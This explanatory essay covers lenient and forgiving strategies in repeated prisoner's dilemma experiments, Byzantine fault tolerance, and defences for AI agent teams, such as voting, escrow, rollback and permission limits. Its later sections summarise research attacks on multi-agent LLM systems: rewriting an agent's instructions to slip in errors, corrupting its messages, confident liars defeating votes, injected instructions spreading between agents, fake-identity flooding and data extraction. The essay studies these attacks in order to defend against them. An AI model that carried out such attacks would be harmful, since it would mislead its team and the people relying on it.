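Generous tit for tat uses the same probability for two different decisions, which Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012) separate in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*. Leniency means not retaliating for the first defection, and forgiveness means returning to cooperation after retaliating. A player can have either trait without the other. A player who uses strict tit for tat is forgiving but not lenient, because they retaliate at once but stop as soon as the other cooperates. One who waits for two consecutive rounds with a defection and then defects for ever is lenient but unforgiving.

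Lenient players have a high threshold for retaliating. If one move in eight goes wrong, a constant defector defects in 7/8 of rounds, and a player who always means to cooperate defects in 1/8. One defection therefore has a likelihood ratio of 7 in favor of a constant defector. If 23% of partners are constant defectors, a defection in the first round raises the chance that the partner is one to 68%, and a second in a row raises it to 94%. A player with a threshold between those figures should let the first defection pass and retaliate after the second. If the partner had cooperated once before the first defection, the two moves would cancel out and the chance would still be 23%.

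Forgiveness depends more on the other player's later conduct and on whether the punishment was enough to deter another offence. A player with a low threshold for retaliation may retaliate early and still make peace quickly if the players have some way to end the feud.

### An experiment with accidental defections

Fudenberg and colleagues tested these traits with 384 volunteers at Harvard. Anonymous pairs played each other through computers. After each round there was a 7/8 chance that the game would continue, so games lasted about eight rounds. After each game, players moved on to a new partner. A player who cooperated lost 2 points, and the partner gained 3, 4, 5 or 8, depending on the session. In the main sessions, the computer reversed one move in eight. Players knew this rate and were told when the computer had reversed their own move, but not when it had reversed their partner's.

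To measure leniency, the researchers counted how often a player kept cooperating after a partner's first defection. To measure forgiveness, they looked at players who had started by cooperating and then defected after a partner did, and counted how often those players went back to cooperating. The results come from the last four games of each session, when players had some experience.

| Benefit to partner ÷ cost | Cooperation in all rounds | Leniency | Forgiveness |
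|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 32% | 29% | 15% |
| 2 | 49% | 63% | 18% |
| 2.5 | 61% | 67% | 33% |
| 4 | 59% | 66% | 32% |

The paper's text gives 17% for leniency in the first row, but either figure is far below those in the other rows. Leniency rose sharply when the ratio went from 1.5 to 2 and then levelled off. Forgiveness rose only when the ratio went from 2 to 2.5.

In every session, a player lost 2 points when exploited in one round, so the researchers never lowered M directly. They raised F by increasing the benefit of cooperation, so that players lost more by breaking with a partner who meant no harm. In the sessions with the highest ratio, they estimated that 23% of players always defected, as in the example above. The most common cooperative strategy in those sessions was to retaliate only after two defections in a row, and it earned more on average than any other strategy players used.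 At the lowest ratio, always defecting earned the most.

Accidents also affected leniency. With the ratio at 4, leniency was 42% when the computer reversed no moves, 77% when it reversed one in sixteen, and 66% when it reversed one in eight. The fall at the highest error rate surprised the researchers, since a single defection is weaker evidence of hostility when accidents are more common. One possible explanation is that more players were constant defectors at that rate, an estimated 23% compared with 5% at the middle rate. By the same calculation as before, a first-round defection would mean a 68% chance of facing a constant defector at the highest error rate, compared with 44% at the middle one.

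Many players wrote afterwards that they had given partners the benefit of the doubt because they thought the first defection was an error. Kindness seems to explain less, since players who gave more when dividing money with a stranger were no more lenient than the rest. FORRT's *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, records that Camerer and colleagues successfully replicated the experiment in 2016, meaning that they found a statistically significant effect in the same direction.

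### Paying the victim back

Fudenberg and colleagues found that the riskiness of tit for tat poorly predicted how much people cooperated when there were errors. Tit for tat became the less risky choice only at a ratio of 2.5, but the largest rise in cooperation came between 1.5 and 2. Bigoni, Casari and colleagues reanalysed the data in *It's Payback Time* (2022) and argued that the test had used the wrong strategy.

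They proposed a strategy called Payback. After a one-sided defection, the victim defects while the offender cooperates. Once the victim has been compensated in this way, both return to cooperation, so an accident normally leads to a single retaliation. With a ratio of 4 and one move in eight going wrong, a game between two Payback players is worth 38.8 points to each, compared with 30.6 under tit for tat and 19.6 if both players defect forever after any defection.

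Payback becomes the less risky choice at a ratio of 2, where cooperation rose most. The figures from Bigoni and colleagues imply that a player should start by cooperating unless the chance of facing a constant defector is above 19% at a ratio of 1.5, 60% at 2, 73% at 2.5 and 87% at 4. At a ratio of 1.5, about 29% of players were constant defectors, which is above the 19% threshold.

These thresholds may also explain why leniency levelled off. Suppose players start from the estimated share of constant defectors in their session and give up on a partner once the chance that the partner always defects reaches the threshold. At each of the three higher ratios, a single first-round defection is then not quite enough to make them give up, but two in a row are. The calculation is rough because it allows for only two kinds of partner, and at a ratio of 2 the first defection raises the chance to 59%,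 barely below the threshold.

The strategies people used are harder to identify, because the estimates cover only the strategies that researchers list as candidates. When Bigoni and colleagues added Payback to the list, the estimated share of tit for tat fell to zero in four of the six versions of the experiment. Breitmoser (2013), in *Cooperation, but no reciprocity*, proposed another pattern, in which players respond at random after one has cooperated and the other defected. This dispute doesn't affect the finding that people often tolerated a first defection, because the researchers counted those moves directly.

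### Experiments that changed the loss from exploitation

Blonski and colleagues varied the exploited player's payoff in games without errors. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, list nine versions of the Blonski experiment, with 200 subjects in all. Two versions differ only in the exploited player's payoff. With payoffs rescaled so that mutual defection is worth 0 and mutual cooperation 1, defecting against a cooperator earned 2 in both, while the exploited player lost 1 in one and 8 in the other. Both games had a 75% chance of continuing after each round.

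The standard condition requires a continuation probability of at least 50% in both versions, so it predicts no difference between them. The riskiness condition requires at least 67% when the loss is 1 and at least 90% when it is 8. In the threshold formula, F is 2 in both versions, and raising M from 1 to 8 cuts the threshold from 67% to 20%. Where the two conditions' predictions differed, cooperation changed as the riskiness condition predicted. *A New Approach to the Analysis of Cooperation Under the Shadow of the Future* cites a later experiment by Mermer and colleagues (2018) as consistent with this result.

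Only 20 people played each of those two versions, so the data Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled from 15 papers, with 2,415 subjects, are more persuasive. On the same scale, by the seventh game, each extra point of loss from being exploited lowered first-round cooperation by about 8 percentage points, and each extra point of temptation lowered it by about 12. These games had no accidental moves, so they show how willing people are to trust a new partner, which is related to leniency but not the same.

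The evidence is less favourable when people play only once. In *Risk, Temptation, and Efficiency in Prisoner's Dilemmas*, Gaechter, Lee and Sefton (2020) varied the temptation to defect and the risk of exploitation separately in such games. Temptation had the largest effect on cooperation, and risk had no significant effect. A researcher writing for LSE argues instead that people fail to cooperate mainly because they fear being exploited.

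The threshold formula suggests that lowering M may have less effect in a single game than in a repeated one. In a single game, a player who cares only about money gains by defecting even against a cooperator, so that player won't respond to a lower M, just as a state with a predatory motive won't. In a repeated game, the prospect of future cooperation can make F positive. Communication may also change which payoffs matter. Andres (2024) found in *Equilibrium selection in infinitely repeated games with communication* that a different patience condition predicted cooperation better when players could talk before choosing their strategies.

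### What small stakes leave open

A larger benefit from cooperation clearly made people more lenient. A smaller loss from exploitation made people more willing to start cooperating, but neither Blonski and colleagues nor Fudenberg and colleagues tested whether it makes them slower to retaliate after a possible accident. A direct test would vary S, the payoff for cooperating when the other player defects, in a game with errors. It would also need to measure forgiveness separately, because the ceiling formula suggests that a higher S could make players more trusting at first but less forgiving later.

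Laboratory losses are also small. In Fudenberg and colleagues' experiment, 30 points were worth a dollar, so being exploited once cost about seven cents. The average player earned $22, including $10 for showing up. Multiplying every payoff by a thousand would leave the threshold unchanged, because F and M would grow by the same factor, although people might think harder about their choices.

Ruin differs from other losses because it ends the game. If a player earns nothing after being exploited once by a constant defector, then with the textbook payoffs and δ at 0.75, M rises from 1 to 4 because the player also loses the payoffs from every later round. The threshold falls from 80% to 50%. Laboratories can't ethically expose their subjects to ruin, so these experiments can't show how patient people are when a single mistake would ruin them.

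Larger stakes would also give opportunists more reason to look for weaknesses in lenient strategies. At a ratio of 4, a player who defected in the first round and then retaliated only after two defections in a row would have earned 0.2% more than the best cooperative strategy. At a ratio of 2, a similar strategy would have earned about 5% more. Hardly anyone in the experiment tried this, perhaps because they could gain only a few cents.

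## Computer networks and AI teams that tolerate hostile members

A player who forgives a first defection must still decide, after the second or third, whether the partner is an enemy, but a group of computers can sometimes put that decision off indefinitely. If several machines do the same job and act only on results that enough of them support, one hostile machine can't change the outcome, and the others can keep working alongside it without identifying it.

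### Four generals and one traitor

Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982), in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, worked out how many computers a network needs to tolerate faulty or hostile ones. They imagined generals camped with their divisions around an enemy city. The generals can communicate only by messenger and must agree whether to attack or retreat, but some may be traitors who tell different colleagues different things. A traitor stands for any computer that sends conflicting information, whether because a part has failed or because somebody hostile controls it.

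The problem reduces to how one general, the commander, sends an order to the others, his lieutenants. All the loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the order he sent. Each general can then take a turn as commander and report his opinion, and everyone follows the majority.

Three generals can't do this if one may be a traitor. Suppose a lieutenant hears "attack" from the commander, while the other lieutenant claims to have heard "retreat". Either the other lieutenant is lying or the commander gave them different orders, and the first lieutenant can't tell which. He has to attack in case the commander is loyal. The other lieutenant must obey the order he received for the same reason, so a treacherous commander can send one of them forward and the other back.

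With a fourth general, the lieutenants (A, B and C) can follow a simple procedure:

1. The commander sends an order to each lieutenant.
2. Each lieutenant tells the other two what he received.
3. Each lieutenant obeys the majority of the three orders he now knows about, and retreats if there is no majority.

Suppose the commander is loyal and orders an attack, but C is a traitor and tells the others he heard "retreat". A and B each have two reports of "attack" and one of "retreat", so they both attack. Suppose instead that the commander is the traitor and tells A and B to attack and C to retreat. All three lieutenants end up with the same reports, two for attack and one for retreat, so all three attack.

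A sees the same messages in both cases, so he can't tell whether the traitor is C or the commander, and he doesn't need to know.

In general, a group needs at least 3f + 1 members to withstand f traitors. Three generals cannot cope with one traitor. If six could cope with two, then three could cope with one by each simulating two of the six, so six cannot cope with two either. Even rough agreement, such as on an attack time to within ten minutes, requires as many members.

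Unforgeable signatures make the task easier. A lieutenant can't misreport a signed order, and a commander who signs two different orders reveals himself as a traitor, so three generals can cope with one traitor. A majority vote on the generals' own opinions still needs more loyal generals than traitors. Lamport's later note on *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults*, the trio's earlier paper, therefore gives 2f + 1 as the number needed to tolerate f traitors with signatures.

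### A file service that tolerates hostile machines

The generals' procedure needs many messages. With seven generals and two traitors, the last round alone can take 120 messages, and with ten generals and three traitors it can take 3,024. The procedure also works only if a general can tell when a message is missing, which is difficult on the internet, where a silent machine may just be slow.

*Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (Castro and Liskov, 1999) describes a faster method for such networks. Suppose four machines, at most one of them hostile, keep copies of the same files. One acts as leader, gives each request a number and passes it on. The machines then tell each other which request they received under that number. Once three of the four agree, no other request can take the same number, because any two groups of three share at least two machines, at least one of them honest. The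 machines then exchange another round of messages to confirm that enough of them know about the agreement for it to stand even if the leader changes. Each machine carries out the request and replies to the user, who accepts an answer once two machines have given it. If the leader stalls, the others replace it after a time limit.

This method needs 3f + 1 machines even with signatures. Because f members may never answer, the group can't wait for everyone. But the silent members may be honest machines with slow connections, and f of the members that did answer may be hostile. In that case, the honest answers outnumber the hostile ones only if the group has more than 3f members.

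In a standard test, Castro and Liskov's file service ran just 3% slower than an ordinary one on a single machine, partly because it used the slowest kind of cryptography only when something went wrong. They later added a routine that regularly restarts every machine from a clean state, whether or not anyone suspects that machine.

### The odds for a group of seven

A group of seven can tolerate two hostile members. If each member has an independent 5% chance of being compromised, the chance that three or more are compromised is about 0.4%. If all seven are always compromised together, that chance is 5%, the same as for a single machine. The table also includes a case in which the members are compromised all together or not at all half the time, and independently the other half.

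| Members | Hostile members tolerated | Chance of failure if independent | If they share a fate half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5% | 5% |
| 4 | 1 | 1.4% | 3.2% |
| 7 | 2 | 0.4% | 2.7% |
| 13 | 4 | 0.03% | 2.5% |

Redundancy helps only if the members are fairly reliable. If each member has more than about a 26% chance of being compromised, a group of seven is more likely to fail than one member alone.

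Redundancy also raises the amount of evidence an operator needs before replacing a suspect. Suppose a system failure costs 1,000 and replacing a harmless member costs 200. If the system is a single hostile machine, leaving it in place loses 1,000. Replacing it loses 50 on average, because the new machine has a 5% chance of being compromised too. M, the cost of a missed threat, is therefore 950, and the threshold is 17%. In an independent group of seven with one hostile member, the system fails only if at least two of the other six are also compromised, which has a 3.3% chance. Replacing the hostile member brings the chance of failure back to 0.4%. M is then 29, and the threshold rises to 87%.

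Expelling the suspect without replacing it would leave the chance of failure at 3.3%, because the remaining six could tolerate only one hostile member.

### Faulty members in AI teams

Most teams of AI agents have no such guarantee, because they divide a job among their members instead of having each member do all of it. Laws and Lazou (2026), in *Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Hop-by-Hop Task Decomposition*, studied agents that pass parts of a task to one another with nobody in charge. A single malicious agent could cause up to 100% of tasks to fail.

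How much damage one bad member does depends on how the team is organised. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, compared six existing systems on programming, trick arithmetic questions, translation and judging the quality of texts. They used two methods to make one agent faulty without warning the others. AutoTransform rewrites the agent's instructions so that it keeps doing its job but slips in errors that are hard to notice. AutoInject leaves the agent unchanged but corrupts its messages on the way to the others, by default a fifth of the lines in every message.

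| Team structure | Example | Average score without faults (out of 100) | Points lost with one faulty agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | An analyst passes work to a coder, who passes it to a tester | 61.4 | 23.7 |
| Flat | Two agents discuss the work as equals | 60.9 | 10.5 |
| Hierarchical | Two agents debate and a third judges | 60.4 | 5.5 |

Huang and colleagues attribute the hierarchy's advantage to the agent at the top, which sees several attempts at the same task and can reject a bad one. A linear team has only one coder, so the tester sees only that coder's work. The hierarchy's performance also fell least when they used a different company's model, although the ranking of the other two structures then depended on how they introduced the errors.

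However, a hierarchy resists a bad worker much better than a bad leader, and in the main tests the faulty agent in the hierarchical teams was never the one at the top. Huang and colleagues also corrupted two agents at once in a four-agent team working on arithmetic. The team scored 16 when AutoTransform corrupted only the solver, 14 when it corrupted the solver and the critic, and 2 when it corrupted the solver and the planner, which directs the others.

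The study also tested two repairs. The "Challenger" is an instruction to every agent to question what it receives, and the "Inspector" is an extra agent that reads and corrects all the messages. In a linear programming team, AutoTransform cut the score from 76.2 to 43.3, and the two repairs together raised it to 75.0, recovering 96% of the loss. But the Inspector would be an attractive target for an attacker because it can rewrite every message. The agents could also be fooled by false claims. In one example, the team accepted faulty code with a comment saying that the bug had been fixed.

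### AI teams that vote

Some researchers have tried to build protection into how agents combine their answers. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, had each agent report its confidence along with its answer and adopt a neighbour's answer if the neighbour was more confident. They claimed that the method could withstand six malicious agents out of seven, compared with the classical limit of two.

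The claim was tested on an easy case, in which the "malicious" agents were weaker models making honest mistakes. The researchers chose ten questions per task that strong models tended to get right and weak ones wrong. The best results, 100% on both main tasks when every agent could talk to every other, came from measuring confidence inside the model, which another firm running a hostile agent is unlikely to allow. When the researchers instead asked the agents how confident they were, the same network scored 90% on mathematics and 30% on judging whether requests were safe.

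A liar can claim to be certain. In *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) put three such liars in a team with four honest agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol, a strong recent model. The honest agents solved every problem from a 2025 mathematics competition without any discussion, but got only 10% right after exchanging answers by Zheng and colleagues' method.

Lee and colleagues' own method does not use agents' claims about themselves. Each agent scores the answers it receives, discards up to three of those it rates below its own, and then revises its answer. This way, the four honest agents got 93% right despite the three liars.

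Three liars out of seven is also beyond the classical limit, but this doesn't contradict the theorem. Lamport's generals can only count votes because they can't check whether "attack" is the right order. Agents can check mathematics, and an agent that recognises a correct answer doesn't need a majority. The protection is therefore only as good as the agents' judgement. These strong agents would have done slightly better alone, while in another test weaker agents improved from about 43% to between 55% and 60% by listening to stronger ones. The liars also only repeated wrong answers with complete confidence, and a cleverer attacker might write arguments designed to win high scores.

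Language models are much less reliable when they have to run the agreement procedure themselves. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) asked groups of agents to settle on any one of the numbers they had started with. The agents had no stake in which number was chosen. Even with no hostile members, only 41.6% of 600 runs ended in a valid agreement, and larger groups did worse. Hostile members mostly stopped the group from agreeing and rarely got a bad number accepted.

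Groups with no hostile members also agreed less often when their instructions warned that there might be some. With the larger of the two models, they agreed in 59.1% of runs with the warning and 75.4% without it. Both models were small, and stronger ones may do better. But ordinary software can count votes without mistakes, so a sensible design would have the language models supply the answers and a conventional program run the vote.

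### Copies that fail together

The main objection to all these schemes is that AI agents are often copies of the same model or run on models with similar training, so an attack that works on one will probably work on the others. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) attributes this problem to classical theory assuming that failures are independent. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) more accurately states that the guarantee holds whenever no more than f members are faulty, for whatever reason. Independence matters for estimating how often that condition will be met.

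Separately written programs had the same weakness long before language models. According to *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), Knight and Leveson found that programs written independently for the same job failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would explain, because people with similar training make similar mistakes in the same difficult places. The paper also cites a recent study by Nogueira and colleagues, who tested twelve AI models on 224 programming problems. A majority vote among five models improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if their errors had been independent.

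Tests in other fields suggest the same. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, which come from three companies. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means they rise and fall exactly together. The figure for human forecasters is usually between 0.1 and 0.3. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

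Choosing better models may not help. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models shared more of their errors. It also found that two models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong.

These studies measured unintentional mistakes, so a correlation of 0.77 is not the chance that one attack will compromise two models. But they do give a reason not to start by assuming that models fail independently. In the table of odds, a group of seven has a 2.7% chance of failure if its members all have the same outcome half the time, and nearly doubling the group lowers that only to 2.5%.

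Shared weaknesses also mean that the operator should act on much less evidence. In that half-shared case, if one member is hostile, there is an even chance that all seven are, and waiting loses 516 on average. Replacing one member would hardly help, so the operator has to consider stopping the whole group. If stopping it needlessly loses 200, the threshold for doing so is 28%, compared with 87% for replacing one member of an independent group.

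An operator can mix models from different companies and give them different instructions and sources of information, much as a nuclear power spreads its missiles among submarines, trucks and silos. Nogueira and colleagues found that such variety helps, but not nearly enough to make errors independent. *The Honest Quorum Problem* (2026) therefore treats the independence of models with different providers or instructions as a hypothesis that operators still have to test. Adding weaker models for variety also raises the average member's chance of failing.

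Members can also rely on the same bad evidence. Lamport and colleagues warned that their method ensures only that everyone uses the same input, not that the input is correct. Seven honest agents that read the same doctored web page may agree on a falsehood, just as several American command posts saw the same false attack in 1979.

Language-model agents can also be compromised through the discussion they use to correct each other. A hidden instruction in one agent's answer may take over the agents that read it, whereas a message can't turn one of Lamport's loyal generals into a traitor. As *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) points out, the number of compromised members can then grow while the system is running.

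### Fake members

A vote protects a group only if one attacker can't cast many of the votes. In a 2002 paper, John Douceur called the use of many false identities a Sybil attack. A group of ten can tolerate three hostile members, so seven honest members can withstand three fake ones. Adding a fourth fake member breaks the guarantee, because a group of eleven can still tolerate only three.

Taking over four well-run computers is hard, but starting four more copies of an AI agent may take a few seconds and very little money. Signatures don't prevent this, because they prove which account sent a message but not that two accounts have different owners.

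The simplest defence against forged identities is a fixed list of members. A company that runs its own seven agents knows which ones may vote. In an open market, where agents from unknown owners come and go, somebody has to check who is behind each account, and whoever does the checking becomes a new target. Another defence is to make each vote expensive, for example by requiring a deposit that the owner can lose for proven misconduct, though this limits poor attackers more than rich ones. Berdoz and colleagues ruled out forged identities in their tests, so their results don't cover this danger.

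### Answers that don't match

Lamport and colleagues assumed that all working machines would give the same output. This assumption is reasonable for a calculation, but seven honest agents asked to plan a holiday will produce seven different plans, and none will have a majority.

*Securing Multi-Agent Systems by Design* (2026) replaces the vote with a measure of similarity. The system converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and selects the answer closest to a large enough share of the others. This works if hostile agents are a minority and the honest answers resemble each other. If good answers vary widely, a few coordinated hostile agents could form the tightest cluster. A sound but unusual answer may also lose to a mediocre one that resembles the rest.

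Agents can also judge the answers instead of comparing them. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo, 2025) describes a system in which some agents write answers while others independently score and rank them. The system combines the scores in a way that limits the influence of hostile judges. It has no leader, because each hostile leader would force the group to start again, which takes a long time with language models. The judges still need to share some idea of what makes a good answer, and they are more likely to do so for a computer program than for a holiday plan.

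A narrower question is sometimes easier to vote on. Agents that would each write a different travel plan may still agree on whether a given plan exceeds the budget, or whether a payment goes to the right account. They have to vote on the payment before the money moves, because a later vote can't recover it.

### The price of redundancy

Castro and Liskov's 3% measures only the delay. Their service still needs at least four machines to do the work of one, and AI agents need further computation to read and judge each other's answers. Lee and colleagues' method takes 91 model calls for seven agents and six rounds of discussion, while a single agent would need one.

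Whether this is worthwhile depends on the stakes. If a failure costs 1,000 and each agent has a 5% chance of being compromised, a single agent loses 50 per job on average and an independent group of seven loses about 4. The six extra agents save 46, so they are worth adding if each costs less than about 7.7 per job. If half the time the agents are either all compromised or all sound, the limit falls to about 3.9. Few operators would pay that much per agent to summarise an email, but some might to check a large transfer before approving it.

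Redundancy makes leaks more likely. A hostile member of a group of seven can't change the result alone, but it can copy whatever the group shares with it. If each member has an independent 5% chance of being compromised, there is a 30% chance that at least one of the seven is. In Laws and Lazou's tests, a malicious agent extracted up to 94% of the relevant earlier tasks from honest agents. An operator can reduce this risk by removing names and account numbers before sharing a task, but then the members can't check those details.

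## Undo, escrow and temporary limits on AI agents

An AI agent that buys from a stranger usually deals with a single seller, so it can't outvote a dishonest one. It can still limit its losses if the seller cheats. It can pay through a third party, keep its own files in a form it can restore, delay any irreversible step, and give the seller very little money or access at first.

### A purchase through escrow

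Suppose a small firm's purchasing agent wants to buy translated manuals from a seller's agent it has never dealt with. The manuals cost 1,000 and are worth 1,200 to the firm. If the buyer refuses an honest seller, the firm misses a gain of 200 (F). If the buyer pays in advance and the seller delivers nothing, the firm loses 1,000 (M). The threshold for refusing to deal is therefore a 200/(200 + 1,000), or 16.7%, probability that the seller will cheat.

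With escrow, a third party holds the money until the manuals arrive and returns it if they don't. Suppose a failed deal then costs the firm only 50, for the fee and the delay. M falls to 50, and the threshold for refusing rises to 200/(200 + 50), or 80%. If the chance of cheating is 30%, the firm loses 160 on average by paying in advance but gains 125 by paying through escrow. Escrow also makes cheating less attractive, since a seller who takes the order and disappears gets nothing.

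*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), a paper on the shared systems that agents will need, lists escrow among "commitment devices", which hold parties to their promises. A smart contract, a program on a blockchain that pays out when certain conditions are met, can do the same. The other agent can inspect the contract before relying on it. But the contract needs a reliable digital source to confirm that the conditions were met, and it is much harder to check that a translation is good than that the file arrived.

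Mistakes by the escrow holder quickly reduce the benefit. If it wrongly pays one cheating seller in five, the buyer loses an average of 240 when cheated, and the threshold drops from 80% to 45%. The seller is also at risk, because a dishonest buyer may claim that good manuals were useless, get the money back and keep a copy. Escrow therefore works best for things whose delivery and quality an outsider can verify.

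### Restoring files and cancelling bookings

A hostile agent can also do damage inside the buyer's own systems, for example by sending instructions that lead the buyer's agent to overwrite records. The simplest protection is to save a copy of the records beforehand and restore it afterwards.

In *GoEX*, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) described GoEx, an early program that carries out the actions a language model proposes and tries to keep each one reversible. People usually checked a model's code or commands before running them, which is slow and difficult. Patil and colleagues argued that it is often easier to run the action, look at the result and undo it if it is wrong.

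For files, GoEx saves successive versions with Git, which programmers use to track changes. For a database, it can keep changes provisional until the user accepts them, which guarantees that they can be undone but makes other users wait. It can also make the changes immediately and have the language model write a command that reverses them. Because the model may get that command wrong, GoEx first tests it on a small copy of the database.

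For online services such as Slack, a workplace messaging system, GoEx keeps a table of actions and the commands that reverse them. If an action isn't in the table, the model generates a reversal, and GoEx records whether it worked. The model should then be wrong about each action only once, but even one failed reversal is too many if the action was a large payment. Developers can instead restrict the agent to actions whose reversals they have approved. Patil and colleagues presented a design and did not measure how often its reversals succeeded.

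Restoring a saved copy undoes changes only to what its owner controls, so it can't cancel a hotel booking. *Sagas* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) describes a method for this kind of problem, designed for long database operations that kept shorter ones waiting. The paper proposes splitting a long operation into a series of small ones, with other users' work running in between. If the series can't finish, the database runs compensating transactions, which make up for the steps already completed.

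A travel-booking agent can work the same way. If it books a flight and a hotel but then finds no hire car available, it cancels the hotel first and then the flight, because later steps may depend on earlier ones. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) describes a system that repeats a failed step if the fault looks temporary, then asks the model for an alternative, and compensates for the completed steps only if both fail. According to *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memories over long periods, Chang and Geng brought sagas to teams of language-model agents in 2025 and added separate agents to validate the work.

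Compensation rarely returns everything to how it was. The hotel may charge a cancellation fee, and it may have turned away another guest in the meantime. If the fee is 50, compensation reduces M to 50 rather than to zero.

### Holding an action until the whole task succeeds

Compensation can't undo an email once the recipient has read it. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that treats reversible and irreversible actions differently. In the paper's holiday example, the system makes the bookings at once and is ready to cancel them if the trip falls through. It holds the confirmation email until the rest of the task has succeeded, and tells the agent only that the message is queued.

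In each of 500 trials, a task failed, or should have stopped, before sending its email. The table shows how many emails were sent anyway.

| Method | Emails sent by mistake, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| No protection | 500 |
| Sagas | 400 |
| Restoring a saved state and retrying | 200 |
| Atomix | 0 |
| Atomix, with email wrongly labelled | 300 |

In matching trials, the methods sent every email that should have gone out. Two other methods also let no mistaken emails through, but programmers had to write more code for each tool. The last row of the table shows that the protection depends on somebody labelling every action correctly.

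Mohammadi and colleagues also measured recovery from faults, using customer-service tasks for an online shop. They gave each tool call a 30% chance of failing. Atomix finished 17 of 30 tasks (57%) without leaving errors behind. Restoring a saved state and retrying did about as well, with 16 (53%), while the other methods managed between 0% and 7%. Atomix added microseconds to each call, which is negligible next to the time the tools take. However, the test covered only accidental faults, and Atomix relies on a separate check for whether an action is wise.

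*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that makes an agent's file changes on a hidden copy, holds its outgoing messages in a queue, and records the sources of each result. Suppose an agent investigating a fault reads logs that contain a secret access key, summarises them and prepares a message to colleagues. Each step is routine, but together they may reveal the key. The system can trace the message back to the log and block it, even if the key no longer appears word for word.

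Chen and colleagues tested 45 risky tasks. Without protection, all 45 harmful actions went through. Defences modelled on existing ones stopped 14, detected five only afterwards and missed 26. Cordon stopped all 45. However, its developers built the tasks around five kinds of risk that closely match its rules, so this result doesn't predict how well it would work against an attacker who had studied those rules.

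Cordon took a median of about 4 milliseconds to undo a failed task, and work resumed correctly in all 15 checks. Tasks finished about a quarter faster with Cordon than without it, not counting time spent waiting for human approval, so an operator who needs many approvals would see less of that gain.

Few operators have tools like these. *Exercised, Rarely Recovered* (2026) reviewed 38 systems for running agents and 12 research prototypes. Of the 38 systems, 37 could ask a person for approval, and 37 could confine an agent to a sandbox, a sealed-off part of the computer. None of the 38 offered saga-style compensation for what an agent had done in the outside world, and only three of the prototypes had tested it. *Always-On Agents* similarly found many designs for rollback but hardly any measurements of how well it works.

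Holding an action can also cause a deadlock when both sides do it. A buyer may hold the payment until the goods arrive while the seller holds the goods until the payment arrives. Neither is hostile, but the deal never happens. Escrow solves this because the seller can see that the money is set aside before sending the goods.

### Spending caps and narrow permissions

An owner who doesn't trust any method of recovery can instead limit how much the agent can lose. A spending cap limits M, but it often shrinks the benefit of the deal too. If the firm orders only a tenth of the manuals, M falls from 1,000 to 100 and F from 200 to 20, so the threshold stays at 16.7%.

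A small trial order helps mainly by showing whether the seller delivers. Suppose 30% of sellers cheat, and all of them would cheat even on a trial order. The buyer loses 100 if the seller cheats, and gains 20 on the trial and 200 on the full order if the seller is honest. The trial is worth placing if the chance of cheating is below 220/(220 + 100), or 69%, so the buyer should place it.

A patient cheat will deliver the trial order and wait for the large one. If half the cheats do this, a successful trial reduces the chance that the seller is a cheat from 30% to 17.6%. That is still slightly above the 16.7% threshold, so the buyer should refuse to pay for the full order in advance. It could use escrow for the large order, or increase its orders gradually so that no single one is worth much more to a cheat than continued business.

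The cap also has to cover the agent's total spending. An agent limited to 50 per purchase can still lose 5,000 over a hundred purchases, perhaps to one attacker using a hundred names.

Permissions limit an agent's access, as caps limit its spending. Patil and colleagues call this "damage confinement" and use it where actions can't be undone. An owner might let an agent read emails but not send them, or accept the risk that it sends a pizza to the wrong address but deny it access to the bank account. GoEx chooses which passwords to release by looking for the name of a service in the user's request. This is crude, because a request that only mentions the bank could give the agent more access than the task needs.

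*Agentao* (2026) sets a stricter goal, in which an agent's access depends on its task and the software refuses when the agent's authority is unclear. This will sometimes block honest work, but the owner can usually grant the missing permission in a few seconds. For private information, narrow permissions matter more than any form of undo, because a seller's agent can't leak a customer's passport number if it never receives it.

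### Reversing a deal between two owners

An owner can restore its own files alone, but reversing a deal requires the cooperation of the other party or of somebody with power over both. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* suggests that two users could let their agents trade on condition that a neutral monitor can reverse the transaction. The monitor would do so if it found that one agent had manipulated the other into ignoring its rules. Banks already void fraudulent payments, and the operator of a messaging channel could withdraw a harmful message before more agents read it.

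Sellers may resist such arrangements. An online shop finds it hard to forecast demand if buyers' agents reverse orders unpredictably, and somebody has to pay for deciding which requests are justified. Governments have overruled similar objections before, for example in the American law that lets consumers dispute fraudulent credit card charges.

Being able to reverse a deal can also make owners careless. Suppose an owner can spend 10 per job supervising its agent, which reduces the chance of a mistake costing 1,000 from 2% to 0.5%. Supervision saves 15 per job on average, which is more than it costs. If someone else always reverses the mistake for free, the owner saves nothing by supervising and will probably stop.

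*Infrastructure for AI Agents* proposes using insurance terms such as a deductible (the part of each loss the owner still pays) to deal with this. In this example, the deductible would have to be at least 667 to make supervision worthwhile. But a buyer who could still lose 667 to a cheating seller has a threshold of only 23%, not much better than without protection. A lower premium for owners who can prove they supervise their agents would be a better incentive, because it rewards care without raising M.

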